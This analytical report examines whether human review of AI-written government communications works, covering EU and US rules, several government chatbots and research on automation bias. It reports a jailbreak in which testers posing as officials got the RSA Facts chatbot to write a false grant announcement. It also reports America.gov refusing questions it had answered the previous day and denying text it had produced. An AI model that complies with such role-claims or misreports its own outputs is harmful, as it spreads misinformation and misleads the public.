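The second condition is that a person or organisation has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The concept comes from media law, but the Commission accepts that other deployers can take on this responsibility. The identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or job function should be easy for the public to find. Listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough.

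An agency can meet this condition without naming an official. In the Commission's example of safety warnings, the civil protection agency itself is responsible. A reader who finds a mistake will know which agency to contact, but may not learn who approved the warning.

### What proof the code asks for

The Act doesn't say how a deployer should prove that a review took place. Bontcheva and colleagues drafted a code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, that offers one way. Signing the code is voluntary and isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to a code that the Commission has found adequate. Deployers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more detailed requests for information.

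Under Commitment 4, media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories, which would include government agencies, commit to a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever has editorial responsibility. It must also outline the organisational measures and staff assigned to ensure adequate review. Signatories can scale all this to their size and resources.

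That overview could be useful to a regulator. If a ministry publishes 300 AI-assisted posts a week and its policy assigns one part-time reviewer, the regulator would have good reason to ask how the reviewer examines the substance of each post. But Bontcheva and colleagues add that signatories do not have to document "individual instances" of review. Signatories may choose to record more about the nature of the review.

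Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary from that December, reports that the first draft of the code would have required deployers relying on the exemption to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval. Comments on the draft were due by January 23, 2026, and by June the code no longer included this requirement.

Commitment 4 doesn't explain the change, but two of its provisions suggest arguments against logs. One promises proportionality. A small town hall might struggle to fill in a new form for every post, and the European Commission presents the code as adding no administrative burden. The other protects media freedom, editorial independence and journalists' sources. If a newspaper records who approved each article, a hostile government could demand the list. A critic of logs could also argue that a name and a date prove only that someone signed off.

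One argument for logs is that Article 50(4) concerns what happened to a particular text, whereas a policy describes what an agency intends to do. Under the Guidelines, the mere existence of an editorial policy does not count as review. If a reader complained about a false page and the ministry replied with its policy and a staff list, the regulator still wouldn't know whether anyone had read that page. A log with a name and a date would at least give the regulator a person to question.

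The case for logs is stronger for government agencies. The worry about journalists' sources hardly applies to a flu information sheet, and publishing software can record who approved a page and when, without any extra form. The proportionality argument has some force for very small offices, but even there a shared spreadsheet would be enough. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote one commitment for newspapers, companies and ministries, which gave ministries the same freedom over logs as newspapers, though newspapers need it more.

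An agency that relies on the exemption would still be wise to keep a log of its reviews, because without one it may struggle to prove compliance. The Commission expects deployers outside the code to demonstrate how they complied, and signatories may have to show that they follow their own policy.

### Rules in the United States

#### Translated health information

Since the EU rule is about labels, an agency that doesn't want to review a text can publish it with one. The strictest American counterpart, a federal health regulation cited as 45 CFR 92.201, does not offer that choice. The text is in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any one of three situations:

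- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A notice that the translation came from a machine is no substitute.

Under the eCFR's *Definitions*, the rule binds HHS itself, which includes CDC, and organisations that receive money from HHS. Health programs include health education "for health care professionals or others" and everything a state or local health agency does. A Spanish-language flu sheet from CDC or a county health department therefore seems to be covered. Accuracy is essential in the sheet's advice on when to return to work, but probably not in a notice about a clinic's new car park.

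A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, and must follow accepted ethical principles. They must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, including any specialised vocabulary, without changing, omitting or adding anything. The definition doesn't require a certificate, but growing up speaking Spanish at home is not enough to make a colleague qualified. The rule bars health organisations from relying on unqualified staff to communicate with people who have limited English.

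This rule is more precise than the EU test on competence but weaker on timing and proof. Its paragraph on machine translation doesn't require review before publication or a record of who reviewed what. When HHS's Office for Civil Rights judges whether an organisation took reasonable steps, it gives substantial weight to the importance of the communication and also considers how effective the organisation's written language access procedures are.

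The eCFR showed the review requirement in force on July 20, 2026. On June 1, HHS (2026) had announced that a federal court had struck down part of the wider regulation in a case about its gender-identity provisions, but that "core protections" remained. On July 23, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. The July rule changes a different set of regulations, so it doesn't remove the duty to review translations. But the law behind the health rule takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so the change could affect how firmly HHS enforces the language requirements.

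#### California's two approaches

California's SB 896, a 2024 law, applies when a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services or benefits. The agency must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and tell the person how to contact a human employee. The law does not require anyone to review the message. It is aimed at direct communications such as emails and chats, so it may not cover a fact sheet posted for the general public.

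Under AB 3030, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified human health care provider, such as a nurse, has read and reviewed the message. This is close to the European rule, with a professional licence or certification as the test of competence.

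AB 3030 covers messages to individual patients, so it would apply to a public health department only where the department runs a clinic. It is still a useful comparison because it requires somebody to have read the message, a low bar that the EU's phrase "editorial control" does not state explicitly. Neither California law requires a review log, but the state's separate law on AI-written police reports requires police to keep certain records.

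#### The federal memorandum on AI use

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, is the main White House instruction on how federal agencies use AI. It requires human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A program that helps decide who gets a disability payment would usually qualify, but a chatbot that drafts a web page about those payments usually would not, because no official decides a case on the basis of the draft.

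Emergency messages are harder to classify. An AI-written warning about which road to take out of a fire zone could significantly affect residents' safety, so an agency could reasonably treat the system as high-impact. The memorandum affects ordinary communications indirectly, by directing agencies to write their own generative AI policies with safeguards and oversight. An agency can use that policy to require review of public content. Apart from the rule on health translations, a federal agency's promise to review fact sheets therefore depends mostly on its own policy.

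The table compares the main requirements.

| Rule | Who must review | What | Proof of review | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Under the voluntary code, a policy, a responsible person or body, and an overview of measures and staff | The agency must label the text |
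| 45 CFR 92.201 | A qualified human translator | Machine translations of important or technical health text | No record specified in the paragraph on machine translation | The organisation breaks the rule, even with a label |
| California SB 896 | No reviewer required | AI messages to a person about state services or benefits | None | The agency needs a disclaimer and human contact details |
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider | AI messages to patients about clinical information | None specified | The clinic needs a disclaimer and contact instructions |
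| OMB M-25-21 | Trained staff who oversee the system | High-impact AI, which rarely includes public communications | The agency's own documentation of high-impact uses | The agency must correct or stop the use, unless it grants a waiver |

### Does the exemption reward empty claims?

Critics can fairly object that Article 50(4) gives agencies a reason to claim review whether or not they do it. A communications office may dislike the AI label because it could make readers doubt a sound page. The office can avoid the label by checking each text for an hour, or by glancing at it for ten seconds and calling that a review. Readers would see an unlabelled page in either case, just as they would if a human had written every word. An office that labels its page and admits it had no time to check may therefore look less reliable than one that falsely claims a review.

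The purpose of the label strengthens the objection. Bontcheva and colleagues write that disclosure is meant to tell people that a text has an artificial origin, not whether its content is trustworthy. A review can make a text more accurate, but it can't change where the text came from. If readers have an interest in knowing that a machine wrote the flu sheet, they still have it after the review. The exemption makes more sense if the law is mainly aimed at text no one is accountable for, because someone has checked a reviewed page and someone answers for it.

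Defenders of the exemption can reply that the agency is liable if it leaves off the label without meeting the conditions. Leaving it off amounts to claiming that a competent person examined the text and that somebody holds editorial responsibility. If the reviewer only glanced at the text, the missing label is a breach, even if the text is correct. The agency can't blame the model, since it had to accept responsibility for the publication to use the exemption. It therefore risks a fine that it could have avoided by labeling the text.

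This reply is legally sound, but it deters an agency only if someone is likely to discover that a page wasn't reviewed. Without a label, a reader may never suspect that AI was involved. An obvious mistake might lead to a complaint, but an unreviewed page that happens to be right probably wouldn't. If someone does complain, the regulator may find a policy but no record for that page, because the final code doesn't call for one. In a member state that doesn't let regulators fine public bodies, the agency risks little more than embarrassment.

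Labeling all AI-generated content, whether or not a person reviewed it, would remove the incentive to falsely claim review. It would also remove a reward for real review, since a ministry that checked every fact would carry the same label as one that checked none. If most official pages eventually involve some AI, readers might stop noticing the label. This is a good reason to keep some advantage for agencies that review their content.

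The exemption is defensible on those terms, but dropping the logs weakened the best argument for it. A regulator can enforce liability for a claim of review only to the extent that it can test the claim, and a recorded name and date for each text would have made testing much easier. An agency can partly make up for this by voluntarily disclosing that AI drafted a page and stating who reviewed it, which Article 50(4) does not prevent.

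## Chatbots: answers that no one reads before they are sent

A live chatbot can't meet even the weak reading of a review promise, because nobody glances at an answer before the user gets it. The software typically searches the agency's web pages for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, along with the user's question and the agency's standing instructions (the system prompt). An agency could hold every answer until an employee had checked it, but users would then have to wait, much as they do for an email reply.

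Staff can review only the source pages, the system prompt, test answers and past transcripts. Reviewing these helps them judge what answers people are likely to get, but three recent chatbots show how much such checks can miss.

### A false grant announcement from RSA Facts

South Africa's Government Communication and Information System (GCIS) runs RSA Facts, a chatbot meant to help citizens recognise misinformation. It answers questions by searching gov.za, the government's main website, and the government news service SAnews. *Government's new anti-misinformation chatbot generates misinformation* (Cedras, 2026) describes how the news site GroundUp tested the chatbot in the week before local elections.

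The testers asked for an official-sounding statement that a monthly relief grant would rise to R1,500. The chatbot refused, explained that the grant remained R370 and offered to write a fact-check instead. When the testers told it they worked inside government, it wrote the whole statement, with a date, a headline, and the name and real toll-free number of the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which pays the grant. The statement carried no warning that the announcement was false. The testers got statements like this several times.

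Reviewing the source pages would not have prevented this. In another conversation, the chatbot correctly reported that budget documents keep the grant at R370 until the end of March 2027. An employee who had tried the request once, without claiming to work in government, would have seen the chatbot refuse and might have recorded a pass.

The testers asked for the fake press statement, and anyone could have written one without a chatbot. But RSA Facts also gave false or unsupported answers to plain questions. When asked who had created it, it named two officials of a district municipality who had no apparent connection with it. When asked for a yes or no on whether the government of the African National Congress, President Cyril Ramaphosa's party, was corrupt, it answered "Yes" in three separate conversations. It answered "No" for three other parties, and the official pages it cited didn't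 support these answers.

False news about grants also spreads easily in South Africa. allAfrica's *South Africans Beware, Sassa Not Giving an 'Extra R500'* describes a false claim that older people with chronic illnesses would get a supplement. Users posted the claim in Facebook groups with hundreds of thousands of members, although fact-checkers had already debunked it in 2024. A screenshot of a government chatbot repeating such a claim would make it look much more credible.

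Some of the safeguards worked. When the testers asked RSA Facts to send people to a fake grant website, it gave the real address and warned about sites that steal personal information. It also refused to play a "satirical bot with no rules" and announce that the elections had been postponed, according to the full article, which allAfrica republished. That kind of role-play request is a well-known trick, but the chatbot failed against a simpler one. Although RSA Facts was still a pilot, GCIS had already linked to it from the government's main website and social media. Cedras reports no response from GCIS.

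### Official sources and shifting answers on America.gov

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, operates America.gov. The site promises that "every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources", according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). This promise is about where the information comes from, so an answer can meet it and still be wrong.

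In its test of 37 health questions, CBS News asked about the hepatitis B shot for newborns in three different ways. Each time, the chatbot followed its rule of preferring the newest official source and gave priority to government fact sheets from December 2025, when CDC stopped recommending the shot for every newborn. A federal judge had paused that change in March 2026, restoring the earlier recommendation, but the chatbot never mentioned the court order. It would have chosen the wrong page even if an expert had approved every page when it was published.

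The America.gov chatbot's answers to political questions changed within hours of the launch on September 29. At first it answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that it began to reply that it couldn't answer "political questions" while President Trump was still speaking at the launch event. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on September 30 the chatbot refused to answer a question about election fraud that it had answered the day before.

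The shift from answers to refusals was inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports a refusal at about 9:15 that morning, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. By the afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day.

Someone may have changed the system prompt. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* suggests that GSA did, but the evidence is inconclusive. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question near the model's threshold for being too political could get either response by chance. The site also uses two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may handle such questions differently, and it may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

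Whatever the cause, the refusals affected more than election history. A user asked how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and other services under a new law. The chatbot first cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to give estimates of how legislation would change Medicaid, The New Republic reports. One new instruction can change thousands of answers at once, and the public may never learn who wrote it. By contrast, an editor who makes a comparable change to a GOV.UK page should leave a public note.

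The White House sent Axios, where Lotz works, and CBS News the same sentence, promising that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate information. It did not tell either outlet whether anyone had changed the instructions or would correct the answer about newborns. GSA did not immediately respond to Axios's questions about the chatbot's safeguards.

### Reworded questions to Cal Fire

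Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, bought its chatbot from Citibot. The chatbot draws on the agency's main website and its fire preparation site. In 2025, CalMatters reporters asked it the same question in different words (*Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*). When they asked "What should I have in my evacuation kit?", it listed supplies. When they asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", it gave only a link to the preparation site, sometimes with a message that it wasn't sure about specific items. Two of those three terms appear on the site.

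The reporters also asked whether the Ranch Fire was contained. The chatbot said it was 50% contained as of June 10 and called this the latest update. The figure was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained. The chatbot also said the agency had no job openings, when the state's job site listed two. CalMatters classes these answers as out of date rather than incorrect, but the difference would matter little to someone deciding whether to go home. The chatbot also couldn't give information about evacuation orders.

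Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect the agency's chatbot to answer questions about evacuations, but he asked for patience. Before launch, he and a team of about four tested it with questions they expected from the public. After launch, they read the questions people were asking and worked on the answers. CalMatters saw one result of this work: the chatbot had no answer to "What can you help me with?" in early May, but by mid-June it listed the topics it covered.

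### What the substitutes for review can catch

An agency can limit a chatbot to a set of answers that staff have written or checked in advance. The software then picks the one that best fits each question. This is the only substitute that lets a person review the words before anyone receives them. It would have kept a false grant announcement out of RSA Facts, because the set would not have included one.

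Staff still don't review the choice of answer. If a parent asks about a baby's fever and the software picks the advice for adults, the answer may be dangerous even if every word is accurate. Even if Cal Fire had approved a perfect list of supplies, a person asking about a "go bag" would have received it only if the software recognised the term. Approved answers can also go out of date, and many questions will have no approved answer.

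Testing before launch can reveal missing topics, broken links, bad source pages and frequent errors. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies public agencies' chatbots at the University at Albany, told CalMatters that members of the public should try the system first, because officials may not phrase questions as the public does. Daniel Ho of Stanford University recommended setting performance criteria before choosing a vendor, ideally written by an independent third party. An agency that sets the criteria after seeing the results can choose ones that its chatbot already meets.

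Even a good test covers only a small part of what people might type. A Bluesky user entered "Play Minecraft" on America.gov and got a bureaucratic version of the poem that closes the video game, as Engadget's *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* reports. The chatbot then denied having written it. The exchange was harmless, but hardly anyone would have included that prompt in a test.

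Answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question one time in 20. A tester who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing an error. Asking 20 independent times raises the chance of seeing at least one to about 64%. On America.gov, repeating a question word for word within two hours might only bring back a stored answer, so a tester should vary the wording or wait. The agency also has to test again whenever somebody changes the model, the instructions or an important source page.

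Reading transcripts shows staff what people ask, which is how Cal Fire found answers to improve. But if a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and staff read 2% of them, 9,800 go unread, and users have already received the 200 that staff do read. A random sample of 200 would include about ten examples of a fault that affects 5% of answers, so staff would probably notice it. If only ten of the day's answers contain a dangerous error, the sample has about an 18% chance of including any of them. Staff can improve their odds by also picking out conversations that mention medicines or evacuation, but this wouldn't help them find errors on subjects they didn't expect.

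Reviewers also need transcripts to read. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that America.gov's privacy policy promises the chatbot won't retain people's messages. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* reports that, according to the site's privacy notice, its AI providers keep neither prompts nor responses. The stored answers are filed under a code computed from the prompt, without the prompt's text. This protects people who type in their symptoms, but it may leave GSA with little to sample. Because users don't need an account, GSA also has no obvious way to send a correction to a parent who got the wrong advice about a newborn.

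The last substitute is handover, in which the software passes a conversation to an employee. The user might request this, or a word such as "overdose" might trigger it. The employee can then ask about details the chatbot missed and think about the answer before sending it.

Handover doesn't help when neither the software nor the user detects a problem. The answer about hepatitis B gave a parent no reason to ask for a human. California's SB 896 requires AI messages about state services to include contact details, but people use those only if they doubt the message or want to know more. Handover at night also requires somebody on duty. For emergencies, a chatbot can direct people to services that already answer at all hours. When CBS News described chest pain and a numb left arm to America.gov, the answer began with "Call 9-1-1 now".

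### What an agency can truthfully say

An agency that has done the work could put this notice above the chat box:

> Our staff tested this chatbot before launch and read some conversations afterwards. No one checks an answer before you receive it. Open the linked page before you act on an answer.

It could also link to the test questions, the results and the date of the last test. An agency that keeps no transcripts would have to delete the words about reading conversations. An agency should say that its staff review the source pages only if they do, and GSA could hardly say that about 29,000 websites, most of which other agencies run.

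The phrase "human oversight" is riskier. The UK government's policy uses it for work done on a chatbot before launch, but the public may think it means that somebody is watching the conversation. An agency that promises human review of all its communications "in every case", as CDC does, should state that this promise excludes any chatbot it offers.

### The case for offering one anyway

Someone who needs a form at eleven at night can't phone an office that closed at five, and may not know which agency issues the form. A chatbot can point them to the right page in seconds, even in another language. In the CBS News test, America.gov explained Medicare enrollment periods and Medicaid appeals, and its Spanish answers matched its English ones. But RSA Facts replied in English to a question in isiZulu.

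The White House has also cited an estimate that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). People can't yet complete applications on the site, so the chatbot can reduce only the time they spend looking for information.

Comparing a chatbot only with a carefully reviewed web page would also be unfair, because many people would never find that page. They might ask a commercial chatbot or a Facebook group instead. An official chatbot that links to its sources at least gives them a way to check its answers, though they may be less inclined to check an answer that comes from the government.

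The case for sending chatbot answers without review is strongest when people are looking for forms, deadlines and offices, because they will soon open the official page anyway. It is much weaker for medical advice and evacuation orders, which people may act on at once. For such questions, an agency can stop the chatbot from writing its own answers and instead show an approved answer, an emergency number or a live map that staff keep up to date.

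## How well people catch errors in machine-written material

Human review of a text before release, such as a fact sheet or a chatbot's approved answer, protects the public only if the reviewer notices the errors. In different studies, reviewers of machine-generated medical text dealt with between about a third and almost nine tenths of the flawed drafts.

### The arithmetic of review

The draft error rate is the share of AI drafts that contain a material error before review. The catch rate is the share of those flawed drafts that reviewers correct or stop. Together they determine the published error rate, the share of published items that still contain a material error:

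published error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose AI drafts 1,000 posts for a health department, and 5% of them, or 50, contain a material error. Reviewers who catch 90% of these errors correct 45 posts and miss five, so 0.5% of the published posts contain a material error (0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.005). If the reviewers block the 45 posts instead of correcting them, five of the 955 published posts contain an error, which is still about 0.5%.

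Reviewers can also introduce errors, for example by "correcting" a figure that was right, and the formula does not account for this. If reviewers introduce errors into 0.5% of the 950 sound drafts, they add almost five flawed posts and nearly double the published error rate. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a person to double-check the AI made the results significantly worse on tasks where AI alone outperformed humans. One suggested cause is that people, especially experts, tend to override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

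A better model lowers the draft error rate but may also lower the catch rate. The clumsy mistakes probably disappear first, leaving the subtle ones, and a reviewer who has just read 40 clean drafts expects the next to be clean too. The table shows what could happen if a new model cut the department's draft error rate from 5% to 2%.

| Situation | Draft error rate | Catch rate | Published error rate |
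|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| New model, reviewers as alert as before | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| New model, reviewers less alert | 2% | 75% | 0.5% |
| New model, reviewers much less alert | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |

If the catch rate falls to 75%, the public gains nothing from the better model. The department may not notice, because its reviewers make fewer corrections with the new model in all three cases. A drop in corrections could mean better drafts, worse review or both. Also, if AI lets the department publish four times as many posts at the same published error rate, the public sees four times as many errors.

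### Doctors checking AI drafts

In the experiment closest to an agency's review, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the errors, and only one physician addressed all four drafts. Epocrates reports that the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

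These reviewers knew the subject and could rewrite the text freely. Some of the errors they let through had serious implications for safety, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. If the draft error rate were 5%, reviewers like these would leave a published error rate of 3.3%, more than six times the figure in the example above.

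The study was small, and nobody's health depended on the replies, so the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. But 22% of the drafts were flawed, so the physicians got more practice at finding errors than they would in most offices. Since AI wrote all the drafts, the study can't show whether the physicians would have missed as many errors in a colleague's writing.

An agency might hope to solve the problem with training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical references. Half the doctors got unaltered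 recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning. Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and doctors with the partly flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average across all six cases, so if the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

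Newer models than ChatGPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but the researchers planted these errors, so the trial measured how doctors respond to mistakes rather than how often a model makes them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. Diagnosing a patient is also a different task from checking a flu sheet. The trial does show that people can still be misled by errors after a 20-hour course.

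Reviewers have done much better with medical notes that software transcribes from speech. *For the record*, a review of research on such tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these figures are shares of notes, reviewers fixed about 88% of the notes that had such errors. Transcription errors may be easier to find, since a misheard word often makes the sentence nonsensical and a doctor may remember what was said. But on that reading, almost 8% of the notes still had errors after review because so many drafts had them, so an agency can't rely on good reviewers to make up for a bad drafting tool.

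### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's bad advice despite other evidence, as when a reviewer leaves "48 hours" in the flu sheet with the correct page open. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a reviewer overlooks the missing words about fever medicine because the checking software flagged nothing.

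*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The task involved images and a simulated system, so these percentages don't predict how often an epidemiologist would accept a false sentence.

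People also defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Reviewers in a communications office are therefore more likely to pass a claim whose source is somewhere in a 90-page report than one with its source beside it.

Fluent wording may make automation bias worse, because readers can take good writing as a sign of good information. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, saw an AI translation that changed "μ" (micro) to "milli", making a dose a thousand times too high. According to Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, she told the BBC that such text now flows so naturally that the mistakes are much harder to find. Her account is anecdotal. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent language plausible but found that the studies it reviewed had not tested it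 directly. A good test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and clumsy prose.

Attention also fades over a long session, even when errors are common. The protocol for the trial in Pakistan, *Trust or Verify?*, raises the possibility that mounting cognitive demands gradually make doctors' decisions worse. But six cases, or 18 messages, are far too few to show how a reviewer's catch rate changes over a working day. An agency whose reviewers approve 60 posts a day can't assume that they read the last ten as carefully as the first ten.

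#### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. The classic demonstration is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), a study motivated by tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumors in mammograms. It reported that people's performance became "disturbingly inaccurate" when the targets were rare.

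The psychologist Stephen Mitroff and a colleague found a similar pattern in data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared. This matters for review because drafts can contain many kinds of error. If 5% of drafts are flawed and ten kinds of error are equally common, each kind appears in only one draft in 200. A reviewer may get good at finding wrong dates but still overlook a missing condition.

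How far these results apply to text is uncertain. Searchers in the laboratory know what the target looks like and decide within seconds, and some of their misses may be hasty key presses they would correct if they could. A reviewer of a fact sheet doesn't know what the error will look like, which makes the job harder, but has more time and can look things up. The nearest evidence on written material comes from *Hacking The Human*, which studied the effect with an email task and describes accuracy as falling more and more steeply as the target's frequency approaches zero. However, detecting an attack in an email is a different task from noticing a missing clause in a fact sheet.

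The comparison with visual search is probably closest when a reviewer reads through a draft hoping to notice any mistakes, because someone who rarely finds one learns to stop looking early. A reviewer who has to find a source passage for every claim must check each one, whether or not they expect a problem. Checking a map for misspelled town names is a visual search, so Wolfe and colleagues' warning applies to it almost unchanged.

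#### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring means that the first version people see pulls their judgment toward it. An AI draft also affects what they think about. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which people unknowingly gave more weight to the considerations the algorithm highlighted. A flu sheet that covers fever, rest and fluids makes a reviewer think about those topics. *For the record* notes that omissions are particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognize something that isn't there.

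Sterz and colleagues mention the remedy of showing people the AI's output only after they have made up their own minds, but the evidence for it is mixed. Green reports that asking for a preliminary decision can improve results. In a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed patients with AI as either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The order in which people see the AI's answer may therefore matter less than whether they have something reliable to compare it with.

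### Ten thousand translated Wikipedia articles

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays translators to turn AI drafts into Wikipedia articles in other languages. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by OKA's founder, who writes as 7804j, reports a study of their work. In late 2025, OKA compared the AI drafts of 119 articles in ten language pairs with the final published versions. The articles had taken 1,068 hours to translate. The translators had changed 27% of the AI-generated text. Of their corrections, 74% addressed problems the AI had introduced and 26% addressed weaknesses already in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

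That last figure is a share of the errors, not of the text or the articles, so it doesn't mean that 5% of the sentences were false. Most of the corrections presumably concerned wording, format or references. A reviewer who is mostly fixing awkward phrases will come across a changed meaning only once in about 18 errors, and people are more likely to miss errors that are rare.

The study counted the errors that translators corrected but not the ones they overlooked, so it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. The figures support the founder's conclusion that "you cannot publish this output unreviewed", but they don't show that the output was safe to publish after review.

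404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that Wikipedia editors found invented material in OKA's published translations and restricted several of its paid translators. The errors included swapped sources and unsourced sentences. 7804j acknowledges fabricated citations and cases in which translators "clearly hadn't read their own output". In the most serious case, a translator added material that was not in the original article and cited an unrelated page.

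OKA already required its translators to review every sentence. It paid them by the hour, with no quotas or volume bonuses, so they had less reason to rush than a press officer on deadline. If some reviewers still skipped the reading, an agency can't assume that its own staff read everything just because the policy tells them to.

The founder replies that well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles were ever flagged for such problems, which usually affected only a small part of an article. Editors would probably have noticed if most of the articles had been bad. But readers don't check every citation, so the share of flagged articles is only a minimum for the published error rate. OKA has since added further checks, and its founder now favors putting more resources into verification, even if that makes the work somewhat less efficient.

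### Green's case against relying on oversight

If people miss many errors, a rule that requires human review might make matters worse by encouraging an agency to use a tool that it should have rejected. Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this argument about the algorithms that governments use to help decide whom to detain before trial, which families to investigate and who receives benefits. The argument runs as follows:

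1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.
2. People can't reliably provide this protection. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and put more trust in a system that explains itself even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.
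3. The algorithm therefore goes on making harmful mistakes, while officials and the public believe that someone is catching them. Without that belief, they might have demanded a better algorithm or none at all.
4. When a mistake comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it, although the agency's leaders chose the system and the vendor built it.

Green concludes that the policies legitimize flawed tools and let the most powerful people avoid responsibility. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

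The claim that people can't review effectively is weaker for public-facing content, because reviewers can often look up the facts, such as how long people with flu should stay home. A judge can't do that with a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime. Green also emphasizes that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask those same people to check the predictions. An agency usually adopts a drafting tool because it is fast, and the agency's flu experts are a better source on the guidance than the model is. The good results with transcribed notes also suggest that people can find most errors under the right conditions.

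The point about false security applies much better here. A statement that "our experts review our communication materials" reassures the public equally whether the experts catch 90% of the flawed drafts or 33%. Green also warns that laws against "solely" automated decisions encourage agencies to add a superficial human step, and the EU's exemption from labeling gives them the same incentive. An employee who approved a false post after reading 80 others that day is also easier to blame and discipline than the manager who set that workload.

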